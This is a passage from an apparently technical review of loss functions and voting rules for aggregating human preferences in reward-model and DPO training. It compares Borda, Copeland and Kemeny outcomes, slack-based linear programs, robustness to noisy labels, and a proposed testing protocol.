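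Liu and colleagues present mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it does so only when there is no Condorcet winner. In the five-vote example, C is the Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium always produces C, even though two of the five voters like it least. When there is a cycle, the probabilities depend on the vote margins between options, not on the size of the groups that support them.

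Koriyama and Liang object that NLHF prepares a policy for the worst possible opponent, which may be too pessimistic for a chatbot that faces no opponent. They propose repeatedly replacing a response with another, favouring responses that people prefer to the current one. When a single reward nearly explains the preferences, this procedure gives results close to those of both NLHF and RLHF.

Preference models also take more computation to use. Scoring ten responses takes ten evaluations of a reward model, whereas comparing every pair takes 45 evaluations of a preference model, or 90 if each pair is compared in both orders. Training against a changing opponent requires fresh responses from both policies and a comparison for each pair. Sampling exactly from Nash-MD's geometric mixture would require a sum over every possible response, so language models can only approximate it, for example by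 mixing probabilities one token at a time.

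## Imposing axioms by constraints or by the choice of comparisons

A developer can satisfy an axiom without designing a new smooth loss, either by imposing the axiom as a constraint on the reward or by keeping a convex loss and changing the training comparisons. Both approaches address the fact that, with linear rewards, the logistic loss can reverse a unanimous preference, as can any rule that uses only majority labels.

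### Filling the ranking one position at a time

Ge and colleagues designed a rule for linear rewards called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. Its inputs are the majority preference between each pair of options and whether that preference is unanimous. The rule calculates every option's Copeland score and then fills the ranking from the top. For first place, it goes through the options from the highest score down and picks the first one that some weights would rank first while respecting every unanimous preference. It then fixes that choice and repeats the procedure for each later place.

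Each test is a linear program that searches for weights satisfying a list of linear inequalities, with r(a) ≥ r(b) + 1 for each required preference of a over b. Requiring a gap of 1 excludes no ranking, because multiplying the weights by a large enough number widens any positive gap to at least 1. The required preferences are the unanimous ones, those set by the places already filled, and those that put the tested option above every other option not yet placed. Ranking ten options takes at most 55 programs, while ranking 2,000 could take two million.

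The nine options that Ge and colleagues used to show the limits of majority labels also illustrate this rule. Option M beats all the others by a majority, but no linear reward can put it first. M has a Copeland score of 8. Of the four positive options, P1 and P2 score 6, and P3 and P4 score 5. In one of the sets of votes, no voter puts P1 first, so all five voters prefer M to P1. M fails the test for first place because no weights can put it there, and P1 fails because it has to stay below M. P2 passes because one voter ranks it first and that voter's weights meet every constraint. M then takes second place and P1 third. In another set of votes with the same majorities, everyone prefers M to P2 instead, and the ranking starts with P1, M, P2.

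Ge and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies four axioms. The constraints guarantee Pareto optimality. Pairwise majority consistency holds because a majority ranking is also the Copeland ranking and respects every unanimous preference, so if a linear reward can express it, the rule can place each option in that order. Majority consistency holds because an option that most voters put first beats every rival, and those voters' rankings show that a linear reward can put it first. The fourth axiom, winner monotonicity, requires the top option to stay on top if a voter moves it up. Moving it up cannot improve a rival's Copeland score and can only add constraints, so any rival that could not be placed first before still cannot be.

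### What the rule assumes, and where it jumps

These proofs assume that each voter's full ranking comes from some linear reward. Any voter's weights then respect all the unanimous preferences, so at least one solution exists. Without this assumption, there may be no solution. Suppose options X, Y and Z have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. If every voter ranks Y first, no weight satisfies the constraints, and as Nasipuri and colleagues point out, the rule cannot fill even the first position. They add that a developer cannot test the assumption without collecting complete rankings.

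The rule itself does not need complete rankings. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating the majority and unanimous preferences from a sample, but unanimity is hard to establish this way. If 1 per cent of a population disagrees, 100 randomly chosen people will still all agree 37 per cent of the time.

The procedure provides no loss for gradient training, so it cannot train a neural network end to end. It produces a ranking of the training options and a set of weights that gives this ranking. There are usually other sets of weights that give the same ranking but may order new responses differently, and the rule does not determine which set to use.

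Its output can also jump when the votes change slightly. If the features can express every ranking, the rule is the Copeland rule, which moved C from first place to last when one of five voters switched. The Pareto constraints can cause further jumps, because each one disappears when a single voter dissents.

Ge and colleagues show how much one dissenter can matter by adding the same constraints to the Kemeny rule. In the earlier example with 20 options, all six voters put option 1 first, but Kemeny restricted to linear rankings puts option 2 above it, which violates Pareto optimality. The constraints keep option 1 above option 2. Now suppose three more voters join. Two have the same ranking as one of the original six, and the third prefers option 2 to option 1. The three newcomers alone would also produce a ranking with option 1 above option 2. But when all nine vote together, the preference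 for option 1 over option 2 is no longer unanimous, so the constraint disappears. The best ranking then puts option 2 above option 1, even though eight of the nine voters put option 1 first. This ranking contradicts 32 votes, compared with 34 for the best alternative.

### Letting options deviate from a linear reward

Nasipuri and colleagues make no assumption about the voters. They give each option c the reward

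r(c) = w·x(c) + s(c),

where x(c) is the option's list of features, w is the list of weights, and s(c) is a correction for that option alone, called its slack. A linear program finds the w and s with the smallest total slack, Σ |s(c)|, subject to

w·(x(a) - x(b)) + s(a) - s(b) ≥ η

for every preference of a over b that has to hold. Here η is the smallest reward gap that the program accepts, and each weight must lie between -1 and 1. A solution always exists because slack alone can produce any ranking. In the example with X, Y and Z, a weight of 1 and a slack of 1.001 for Y give the order Y, Z, X, which no linear reward can express.

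If the majority preferences contain no cycle, the program requires all of them. If there is a cycle, Nasipuri and colleagues order the options by their number of majority defeats, fewest first, and drop every majority preference that contradicts this order. This never drops a unanimous preference, because the preferred option always has fewer defeats than the other. A Condorcet winner has no defeats, so it comes first and keeps all its wins. The reward with slack therefore satisfies Pareto optimality, pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency.

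The method can break a cycle by dropping the preference with the largest majority. In the earlier cyclic example (A beats B and B beats C by 3 to 2, C beats A by 4 to 1), each option has one defeat, so the order depends on how the developer breaks ties. The order A, B, C drops the preference for C over A, which four of the five voters share. Weighting each defeat by its size, which Nasipuri and colleagues mention as an option, would put A last and keep that preference.

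The program never needs more than η · ⌊m²/4⌋ of total slack to rank m options, or 25η for ten options, because slacks spaced η apart can produce any ranking even with all the weights at zero. It can need at least half as much if the options' features are so similar that the permitted weights cannot separate any two options by more than η/2.

The total can be positive even when some linear reward satisfies the constraints, because the developer may have set η too high for weights between -1 and 1. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore give an exact test. A linear reward can satisfy all the required preferences unless the differences x(a) - x(b), multiplied by non-negative coefficients that are not all zero, add up to zero. If Y must beat both X and Z, the differences are 1 and -1, which add up to zero, so no weight satisfies both preferences.

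### Why only the linear part can score new responses

Each slack belongs to one option in the training data, so a new response has none. The developer can score it only with w·x, and the guarantees do not cover this linear part. The program keeps all unanimous preferences but treats them like any other majority preference, so its weights depend only on the majority labels. Ge and colleagues' theorem about such rules implies that the linear part can violate Pareto optimality even if a linear reward produces every voter's ranking.

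Minimising the slack can also give poor weights. Nasipuri and colleagues consider four options with a single feature, whose values are -3, -2, -1 and 60. The only voter ranks -1 first, then -2, 60 and -3. With η = 1, the program's solution is a weight of about -0.016, which reverses four of the voter's six pairwise preferences, whereas any positive weight would reverse only two.

Their second program therefore adds a penalty on the linear part to the total slack,

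λ · Σ max(0, η - w·(x(a) - x(b))),

where the sum runs over the required preferences. A larger λ puts more emphasis on the linear part and can require more slack. At any λ, the total slack is at most (η + Δ√d) · ⌊m²/4⌋, where d is the number of features and Δ is the largest distance between two options in a required preference. At low values of λ, a second bound can be tighter. It starts at η · ⌊m²/4⌋ and rises by η times the number of required preferences for each unit of λ.

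An integer version of the program counts the pairs whose gap falls short of η, and Nasipuri and colleagues prove that this count never rises as λ increases. Because the integer version is hard to solve, they instead use the sum of the shortfalls as the penalty, which is the hinge loss on the required preferences. With a large λ, the method therefore resembles training a linear reward with a hinge loss on majority labels, after removing cycles.

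A sum of shortfalls can favour the wrong weight. For the four options above, Nasipuri and colleagues report that the relaxed program with λ = 30 switches to a weight of 0.0158. But by the formula, the shortfalls total about 6.9 at that weight and only 5.1 at the negative weight, which also needs less slack. The relaxed program should therefore keep the negative weight and its four reversals.

### Tests of the slack method

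Nasipuri and colleagues compared both programs with a linear reward trained using the logistic loss. They first simulated 11 voters ranking 50 options with 25 features, and varied how widely the voters' rankings spread around a common linear ranking. Across 20 repetitions at each level of disagreement, the program with the penalty reversed the fewest required preferences. The logistic loss reversed the most, and its disadvantage grew as the voters disagreed more. In a smaller simulation with six options and five features, where a linear reward can express any ranking, neither program reversed any preferences.

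Nasipuri and colleagues then used the deliberation data described earlier, 500 group rankings of four statements each. With all 768 features, the linear part of the program with the penalty reversed 1.39 per cent of the required preferences, compared with 1.59 per cent for the slack-only program and 17.51 per cent for the logistic loss. They describe the improvement over the logistic loss as a 16.12 per cent reduction, but this is the difference in percentage points. The relative reduction is 92 per cent.

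The total slack in the first program was about 0.002. With η at 0.00001, slack alone could have produced all 500 rankings with a total of at most 0.02, so the rankings came mostly from the features.

The reward also had a lot of freedom to fit the pairs it was tested on. The 500 rankings involve 1,500 independent differences between statements, three for each question, and a linear reward with 1,500 features could generally fit any set of rankings. Nasipuri and colleagues repeated the test after compressing the features into fewer dimensions. The table shows the percentage of preferences that each method reversed.

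| Features | All required: program with penalty | All required: logistic loss | Unanimous: program with penalty | Unanimous: logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 23.48 | 25.71 | 9.26 | 8.34 |
| 250 | 20.60 | 23.91 | 8.04 | 6.29 |
| 500 | 13.31 | 20.50 | 5.07 | 3.34 |
| 768 | 1.39 | 17.51 | 0.44 | 2.24 |

With 500 or fewer features, the program's overall advantage shrinks, and the logistic loss reverses fewer unanimous preferences than the program does. This is probably because the logistic loss trains on individual votes, so a 5-0 preference affects the weights more than a 3-2 preference does. The program treats the two alike, which matters when the features cannot satisfy every preference. Giving unanimous pairs a larger λ might help, but Nasipuri and colleagues do not try it.

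The baseline makes the cause of the improvement hard to identify. The logistic loss used individual votes, while the programs used majority labels, so the comparison changes the data as well as the method. Training the logistic loss on majority labels would have separated the two effects. The researchers also limited its optimiser to 100 iterations and its weights to the same range as the programs' weights. The limit on the weights probably hurt the logistic loss more, because that loss keeps improving as correct gaps widen, whereas the programs need a gap of only 0.00001.

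### Comparisons spread evenly over all directions

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the convex loss and change the comparisons. A voter with linear weights v prefers an option with features b to one with features a exactly when v·(b - a) is positive. The voter's choice therefore depends only on the direction of b - a, but the loss also depends on its length. Because choices depend only on direction, they can extend Pareto optimality to responses outside the training data. If every voter prefers a direction, the reward must increase in that direction, even if no recorded comparison points that way.

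They prove that training a linear reward guarantees this property under strong assumptions. The comparisons must cover all directions uniformly and have equal length. Every voter must judge all of them according to a linear reward, and at least two voters' weights must point in different directions. The loss must be convex, bounded below and differentiable, with a nonzero slope at a tie, and it must never increase as the reward gap in favour of the preferred option grows. The logistic loss meets these conditions.

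The proof relies on symmetry. Because the data are the same in every direction, the loss on one voter's comparisons depends only on the length of the reward's weights w and their angle to the voter's weights. For a fixed length, a smaller angle gives a lower loss. Suppose that every voter prefers some direction x but w·x is negative. Reflecting w in the plane perpendicular to x keeps its length and reduces its angle to every voter's weights. This lowers the loss on every voter's comparisons, so w was not optimal. Hollender and Kraiczy move w towards x slightly differently, but their method works for the same reason.

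For the logistic loss, symmetry even determines the direction of the optimal weights w. At the minimum, the predicted preferences must balance the recorded ones, much as the predicted total win rates match the recorded ones when rewards are unrestricted. The optimal w therefore points in the direction of the average of the voters' weights, after each voter's weights are scaled to length 1. If all voters prefer a direction, the average weights also favour it.

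A developer can make the lengths equal by dividing each feature difference by its length before computing the loss. This doesn't change any voter's preferences. The lengths may also vary at random, as long as they vary in the same way for every direction and every voter. If they depend on direction, Pareto optimality can fail even when the directions are uniform. Hollender and Kraiczy construct such a case with two nearly opposite voters and feature differences that are slightly longer vertically than horizontally. They used GPT-6 to complete the proof and checked it themselves.

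Equal lengths are also not enough without uniform directions. In Ge and colleagues' six-option example, scaling every difference to length 1 gives more influence to the unanimous preference for c' over c. The result depends on δ, which sets how much of the second feature c' has. If the larger group contains two thirds of the voters and δ is 0.5, scaling moves the best weights from about (0.47, 0) to about (0.27, 1.13), and c' correctly ranks above c. If δ is 0.1, c still ranks above c' after scaling, because the other comparisons still point in similar directions.

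Uniform directions are harder to achieve. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest looking for overrepresented directions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. A developer could then reweight the comparisons or collect more. Hollender and Kraiczy do not establish how many comparisons would be enough, which matters for a model with hundreds of features. They also ask whether rebalancing is always justified, since some comparisons may be common in the data because they are common in use.

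### Why majorities can still lose

Uniform comparisons do not restore pairwise majority consistency. Suppose one group of voters cares only about the first feature and a smaller group only about the second. To agree with the majority in every direction, w must point in the same direction as the larger group's weights. With the logistic loss, it instead points along the weighted average of the two groups' weights.

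| Share of the larger group | Angle between w and the larger group's weights | Disputed directions in which the reward sides with the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 44° | 49% |
| 60% | 34° | 37% |
| 75% | 18° | 20% |
| 90% | 6° | 7% |

Hollender and Kraiczy prove the failure for every strictly convex loss that meets their other conditions. When the groups are the same size, the optimal weights are halfway between them by symmetry. The optimal weights change continuously with the group sizes, so a slight majority moves them only slightly.

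They doubt that pairwise majority consistency is desirable here, because it would require the weights to jump from one group's direction to the other's as support passes 50 per cent, and in many applications a compromise may be better. Under the logistic loss, the smaller group decides a share of the disputed directions close to its share of the voters. Under leximax Copeland, the weights would jump, because the rule returns the larger group's ranking however small the majority.

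### Near-duplicate responses

The ranking from the logistic loss also depends on how many versions of a response the data contain. In the five votes from earlier (two for A over B over C, three for C over A over B), the loss puts A first. If the developer adds three near-copies of C and voters split evenly between any two of the four versions, A's total win rate becomes 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6, while each version of C has 0.6 + 0.6 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.7. Every version of C then ranks above A, although no voter's opinion of A, B or C has changed.

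Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) study this problem in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. Hollender and Kraiczy credit them with showing that the Bradley-Terry loss becomes robust to such copies when suitably reweighted. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the weighted method keeps other desirable properties of the original.

When an option appears as k exact copies, reweighting can give each copy a weight of 1/k and multiply the loss on each comparison by the weights of its two options. The four versions of C then count as one option, and minimising the loss gives A, B and C the same rewards as before the copies were added. Near-copies require a judgement about similarity, which would normally come from the features. That judgement can be wrong, since two responses may have similar features but differ by a single "not" that matters a great deal to readers.

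These weights preserve the Borda ranking of the distinct responses, so A still comes first, contrary to the majority preference. They also would not fix the problem in Ge and colleagues' six-option example, because each option there has exactly one near-copy. All six would get the same weight, and the minimum of the loss would not move.

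## How to choose a loss in practice

### What a neural network changes

All responses share the same weights in a neural reward model, so training cannot adjust one reward and leave the others alone. If an annotator preferred a to b and g = r(a) - r(b) is the reward gap, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

ℓ'(g) · (∇r(a) - ∇r(b)),

where ∇r(a) describes how r(a) responds to small changes in the weights. The choice of loss affects only the slope ℓ'(g). The other factor depends on the network and changes during training, so convexity in the rewards guarantees less here, but the slope still determines how strongly each comparison pulls on the weights.

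The losses differ most on pairs that the reward model gets badly wrong. The table gives the size of each loss's slope at three reward gaps for such pairs, with a temperature of 1 for the sigmoid loss. The squared loss is (g - 1)², which is lowest when the preferred response leads by exactly 1. If rewards are unrestricted and all pairs are compared equally often, minimising the squared loss fits the reward gaps to the vote margins, so it gives the Borda ranking, as the logistic loss does.

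| Reward gap | Logistic loss | Squared loss | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 0.73 | 4 | 0.20 |
| -5 | 0.99 | 12 | 0.007 |
| -10 | 1.00 | 22 | 0.00005 |

Optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients, so the ratios within a column matter more than the absolute sizes. The gradient from a vote at a gap of -10 is 1.4 times as large as from one at -1 under the logistic loss, 5.5 times as large under the squared loss, and about 1/4,300 as large under the sigmoid loss.

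The sigmoid loss is nearly flat when the reward model strongly disagrees with a label, which is useful if the label is wrong but harmful if the reward model is wrong. Suppose a reward model has learned to favour long responses and scores a rambling answer 10 points above a short, correct one. Even if every annotator prefers the short answer, their labels barely change the weights. Raising the temperature to 10 increases the slope at that gap from 0.00005 to 0.02. However, if training also penalises large rewards, a higher temperature moves the result towards the Borda ranking.

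Another remedy is to train with the logistic loss first and then switch to the sigmoid loss. On the five votes from earlier (two for A over B over C, three for C over A over B), this works at a temperature of 1. After the switch, A's lead over C grows slightly, then shrinks, and C moves into first place. The method would need testing on a language model.

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, study how much a flipped label can change the trained weights. They consider Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats β · log(π(y)/μ(y)) as the reward of response y, where π(y) is its probability under the chatbot, μ(y) is its probability under the reference policy, and β is a constant. As the reward of the truly preferred response rises further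 above the other's, a flipped label's influence levels off under the logistic loss but grows without limit under the squared loss.

Fujisawa and colleagues' loss, Hölder-DPO, multiplies the logistic slope by σ(g)^γ, so the label's influence falls to zero. When γ is 1, the product is the slope of the sigmoid loss, so the sigmoid loss has the same property, although they leave that loss out of their comparison.

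Hölder-DPO is also used to find mislabelled comparisons, on the assumption that a correct model would give a flipped label almost no probability. This assumption fails when people sincerely disagree. If 40 per cent of people prefer the less popular response, a correct model gives each of their votes a probability of 40 per cent.

### Experiments with bounded losses

The sigmoid loss is bounded, because one vote can never cost more than 1. It is also symmetric, meaning that ℓ(g) + ℓ(-g) is constant, here 1. If a share ε of the labels is flipped at random, the expected loss on a comparison is

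(1 - ε) · ℓ(g) + ε · ℓ(-g) = (1 - 2ε) · ℓ(g) + ε.

Random flips therefore only rescale and shift the loss, so its minimum stays in the same place as long as ε is below one half. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to train reward models and chatbots on noisy data.

The result does not in general cover systematic errors, such as those of an annotator who favours GPT-4's responses over GPT-3's regardless of quality, although they suggest that it does. If this annotator wrongly picks GPT-4 in 40 per cent of the comparisons that GPT-3 should win, and makes no other errors, the comparisons that GPT-3 should win count for only a fifth as much as the rest. This can change which reward function has the lowest loss if none fits all the correct labels.

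Their first experiment used pairs of handwritten digits, where the reward of an image was its digit. They drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model, so about 9 per cent favoured the smaller digit before they flipped any. They trained a small convolutional network for 100 passes through 10,000 pairs. The table shows how often it gave the larger digit the higher reward on 1,000 new pairs, averaged over five runs.

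| Loss | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Hinge | 89.4% | 74.5% | 57.6% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |

The ramp loss is a straight-line version of the sigmoid, with a slope of exactly zero for gaps above 1 or below -1. The unhinged loss, 1 - g, is linear everywhere. The network's output is limited to between -20 and 20, which probably explains the unhinged loss's low accuracy without flips. A linear loss is lowest at those limits, so the digits 5 to 9 should all get 20 and the digits 0 to 4 should all get -20. Those rewards order 25 of the 45 pairs of different digits correctly and leave the other 20 tied, for an expected accuracy of about 78 per cent.

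The logistic loss probably did worse here than the sigmoid and ramp losses because the network memorised many of the flipped labels, which still strongly influence training under the logistic loss. Respecting majorities does not explain the difference, because flipping a share ε of all labels multiplies every vote margin by 1 - 2ε, which leaves the Borda, Copeland and Kemeny rankings unchanged. With unlimited data, the logistic loss would also have ranked the digits correctly.

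Nishimori and colleagues then replaced the logistic loss in DPO and trained Llama-3.2 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets. People compared chatbot replies for Anthropic HH, and GPT-4 supplied the judgements for UltraFeedback Binarized. The table gives the percentage of 1,024 test prompts on which GPT-4o-mini judged the trained model's response more helpful than a reference response.

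| Loss | HH, no flips | HH, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| Logistic plus sigmoid (ROPO) | 86.3 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid loss beat the logistic loss throughout, by 1.3 to 3.0 points without flips and by 2.5 to 5.2 points with 40 per cent flipped. The figures in the table have standard deviations of 0.8 to 1.9 points. These come from ten rounds of sampling responses, not ten training runs, so they probably understate the uncertainty.

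The mixed loss in the second row comes from *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which gives the sigmoid term 14 times the weight of the logistic term. Even at a gap of -10, this loss keeps about a quarter of its maximum slope, so badly misordered pairs still affect training. The weighting also changes the voting rule, because 14 is well above the ratio of about 3.8 that puts C first on the five votes at a temperature of 1.

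Liang and colleagues tested the mixture on Mistral-7B with UltraFeedback. With 40 per cent of labels flipped, the mixture had a win rate of 86.34 per cent, compared with 82.67 for DPO. With 20 per cent flipped, the rates were 87.58 and 86.21 per cent. Without flips, DPO did better, at 90.60 per cent to the mixture's 89.19, although Liang and colleagues describe the mixture's improvement as consistent. The DPO figure without flips comes from a model that others had already published, so small differences in training could explain that gap.

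*RE-PO* (2025) reports results on real disagreement, using MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators. It weights each annotator's votes by an estimate of their reliability, instead of using a bounded loss. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark with a language model as judge, this raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B from 39.3 to 44.4 per cent and that of Mistral-7B from 26.4 to 28.8 per cent. The method gave low weight to a substantial minority of annotators, and the benchmark cannot show whether they were careless or consistently held unusual views.

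None of these four papers measures axiom violations in a trained language model. They report accuracy, win rates or detected label errors, and a chatbot can improve on all of these while going against majority preferences. The closest evidence remains Nasipuri and colleagues' count of reversed preferences, which used linear rewards on fixed text features.

Minimising the logistic loss can give the wrong ranking even when a majority prefers the better option in every pair. The five votes meet this condition when the true ranking is C, A, B, but minimising the logistic loss ranks A first. Nishimori and colleagues present a theorem that would support using the logistic loss: under the same condition, minimising any of a broad class of losses, including the logistic and sigmoid losses, recovers the true ranking. However, the proof assumes that the rewards can reach the best possible gap on every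 pair at once. On these votes, that is impossible for the logistic loss. For the sigmoid loss, the rewards can come arbitrarily close by growing without limit, so the theorem's conclusion holds.

### Telling noise from a difference of values

A developer should first find out why annotators disagree, because the same loss can correct errors in one dataset and override a minority's real preferences in another. Liang and colleagues prove that, on a single pair, minimising the sigmoid loss gives the majority's choice a predicted probability of 100 per cent, whatever the size of the majority. The loss therefore tolerates randomly flipped labels, but it also discards the preferences of a sincere minority. Liang and colleagues keep some of the logistic loss partly because its softer predictions might avoid discrimination against minorities.

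Asking the same people again can help separate random error from real disagreement. Suppose a pair splits 60-40. If everyone shares the same view and errs independently 40 per cent of the time, a person's two answers will agree only 52 per cent of the time. If people nearly always repeat their first answer, random error cannot explain the split. They may still share a misunderstanding of the task, so asking for their reasons is also worthwhile.

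The cause of disagreement can vary within a dataset. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) divides its verified comparisons into objective and potentially controversial ones, and questions whether a single reward model can represent the variety of human preferences. A developer could use a bounded loss for the objective comparisons and deliberately choose a voting rule for the potentially controversial ones.

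*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes six DPO variants for noisy labels, several of which filter, correct or down-weight suspect comparisons. These methods are risky when people's values differ. For example, the full ROPO method discards the 20 per cent of comparisons with the highest loss. If 80 per cent of annotators share one ranking, the other 20 per cent hold the reverse, and the reward model agrees with the majority, ROPO would discard all the minority's comparisons.

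Another of the six, cDPO, replaces each label with a softer one, such as 90 per cent for the chosen response and 10 per cent for the other. With unrestricted rewards and equally frequent comparisons, this shrinks the differences between win rates but preserves their order, so the result is still the Borda ranking. cDPO showed no clear gain over DPO in Nishimori and colleagues' experiments.

### Matching the loss to the data and its use

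With one label per pair, a developer can use the logistic or sigmoid loss but cannot determine the majority preference on any particular pair. Computing majority labels requires the individual votes, which many datasets do not include. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, originally gave only the average of five annotators' scores and later added the individual annotations. An average score can hide whether annotators agreed about a response or were sharply divided.

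When each pair has dozens of labels, training with the logistic loss on majority labels gives the Copeland ranking and is easier to optimise than the sigmoid loss. The best rewards for these labels may be infinite, but softening the labels keeps the rewards finite. In the five-vote example, labels of 90 and 10 per cent rank the options C, A, B, with neighbouring rewards about 1.63 apart. For linear rewards, however, softening limits how large the weights can grow, which removes the guarantee of pairwise majority consistency.

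If many majorities are close, a few votes can change the Copeland and Kemeny rankings, and establishing each majority takes many more labels. The logistic loss on individual votes is safer in this case. If majorities form cycles, the Kemeny rule has a clear objective, but gradient descent on the sigmoid loss may end at the wrong ranking.

When each prompt has only a few responses and complete votes, the developer can find the Kemeny ranking by checking every order, which avoids that search. Training with the logistic loss on the pairwise comparisons implied by that ranking then reproduces it if rewards are unrestricted, because each response wins exactly as many pairs as there are responses below it. This works for any voting rule that returns a ranking, so the developer can choose the rule separately from the loss.

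The choice of loss also depends on how the reward is used. If a chatbot generates many responses and shows only the one with the highest reward, Condorcet consistency may be enough, and errors near the bottom of the ranking do little harm. But if developers use the reward to filter out unacceptable responses, those errors matter most.

If RLHF penalises departures from the reference policy, the sizes of the reward gaps matter too. Nishimori and colleagues prove that any reward that ranks the responses in their true order yields a policy with a higher expected true reward than the reference policy. But the amount of improvement depends on the gaps. For an isolated 51-49 pair, the logistic loss gives a gap of 0.04. With a penalty strength of 1, that raises the odds of the preferred response over the other by 4 per cent. The sigmoid loss keeps widening the gap, and a gap of 10 multiplies those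 odds by about 22,000. A developer who uses the sigmoid loss for RLHF therefore needs to limit or recalibrate the rewards.

Finally, a restricted model can reverse preferences under any of these losses. For a linear layer on fixed features, Nasipuri and colleagues' feasibility test shows whether any weights can satisfy all the required preferences. If no weights can, a different loss only changes which preferences the model violates. More features or a larger network may help, but no fixed size guarantees Pareto optimality.

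### The case for the Borda ranking

Overruling a majority can be reasonable. The Borda ranking takes into account how many people prefer each option to each alternative. When voters submit complete rankings, it orders the options by their average position. In the five votes, A's average position is 1.6 and C's is 1.8. Nobody ranks A last, so a developer who wants a response that few people strongly object to may have good reason to prefer A.

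Borda scores also change more gradually than Copeland scores. If one of n annotators changes all their preferences, no option's average win rate moves by more than 1/n. This makes the logistic loss attractive when a developer retrains often, or when nearly identical prompts should get similar rewards.

The developer can partly control the ranking's known weaknesses by giving each prompt a balanced set of comparisons without many near-duplicates. Strategic misreporting is a greater concern with a small group of motivated users than with paid annotators.

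Lanctot and colleagues recommend the sigmoid loss when Condorcet consistency or closeness to the Kemeny ranking is important, and the Fenchel-Young loss when guaranteed convergence or weighting by win rates is more important. Because their Fenchel-Young loss amounts to the logistic loss, the choice is again between Kemeny and Borda. The convergence guarantee applies when each option has its own free rating, but does not extend to the weights of a neural network.

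### Testing the losses on a small sample

A small test can show whether the choice of loss matters for a particular application. For example, 50 people could each rank four responses to each of 100 prompts. This would give 5,000 rankings and 50 votes on each of the 600 pairs of responses.

The prompts should be a random sample of those the chatbot will receive, so that the results reflect real use. The developer can add a separate set of contested prompts to study difficult cases. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) lists several measures of disagreement, including entropy, the share of annotator pairs who disagree, and the share of annotators who did not choose the most common label. For two-way choices with the same number of annotators per response pair, all of these rank the response pairs in the same order. The rankings can differ when annotators also say whether a preference is slight or strong.

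People should provide these votes, because a language model's repeated answers to the same question may vary less than people's do. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared two ways of eliciting such judgements from a model in 120 settings. Repeated sampling predicted the majority label better, but prompting the model for the distribution of opinions captured disagreement better.

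The next step is to compute the Borda, Copeland and Kemeny rankings for every prompt and record how often their top responses differ. If they rarely differ, the logistic loss is a sensible default, and better data will probably help more than a new loss. If they often differ, the developer should read the disputed responses and decide which ranking seems most acceptable before seeing how the trained models perform.

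The developer can then train the same reward model with each candidate loss, holding out some prompts, and count three kinds of violation: reversed unanimous preferences, reversed majorities, and Condorcet winners that do not come first. With 50 votes, a 95 per cent confidence interval excludes a tie only when the split is at least 32-18, so closer majorities need a separate count. Even a 50-0 vote is compatible with about 6 per cent of the population dissenting. Pairs with a single label cannot be used to test unanimity, because Xiao and colleagues define a pair as unanimous if all its recorded comparisons agree, which is always true when there is only one.

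Two more comparisons help identify causes. The first trains a model with each loss on individual votes and again on majority labels, which separates the effect of the loss from that of the labels. The second fits unrestricted rewards to each prompt's votes. A reversal that also appears in this fit comes from the aggregation loss, while one that appears only in the neural network comes from the network or its training. An and Du warn that soft constraints can fail silently and that violations can go unnoticed in expressive models, so a low training loss is not enough to show that the constraints hold.

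For the sigmoid loss, the test should cover temperatures such as 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 with the weight decay held fixed. A good temperature lies in a range where the number of violations hardly changes. It also helps to track the share of comparisons with reward gaps below -5 times the temperature, where the slope of the loss is less than 3 per cent of its maximum. If many of these comparisons have clear majorities, the reward model is probably stuck. The developer should also record violations throughout training, because stopping early with the sigmoid loss can produce the Borda ranking.

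Each setting needs several training runs with different starting weights and data orders. Repeating only the sampling of responses, as in Nishimori and colleagues' language-model experiment, does not measure how much results vary between training runs.

The last check is to resample the annotators. A developer draws 50 people with replacement from the original 50, includes all the votes of each person drawn, and recomputes the rankings, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. Resampling individual comparisons would understate the uncertainty, because one person's choices are related. If 50 people vote in the same proportions as the five votes, C is first under Kemeny and Copeland in about 90 per cent of resamples, and A is first under Borda in about 84 per cent, so Borda's winner is not necessarily more stable even though its scores change more gradually.

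### The methods compared

In the table, "kept" under majorities means that the method returns the ranking that agrees with every majority when such a ranking exists. For linear rewards, the features must also be able to express that ranking. The entries for unrestricted rewards assume that annotators compare all pairs equally often.

| Method | Result | Unanimous preferences | Majorities | Optimisation | Data needed |
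|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss on individual votes | Borda ranking | Kept with unrestricted rewards, not always with linear ones | Can be overruled | Convex in the rewards | One label per pair can be enough |
| Logistic loss on evenly spread comparisons of equal length | A compromise between voters' weights | Kept with linear rewards | Can be overruled | Convex for linear rewards | Comparisons in all directions |
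| Sigmoid loss (Soft Kemeny) | Kemeny ranking if penalties are weak | Kept with unrestricted rewards, not always with linear ones | Kept if rewards can grow and training finds the minimum | Non-convex, with vanishing gradients | One label per pair can be enough |
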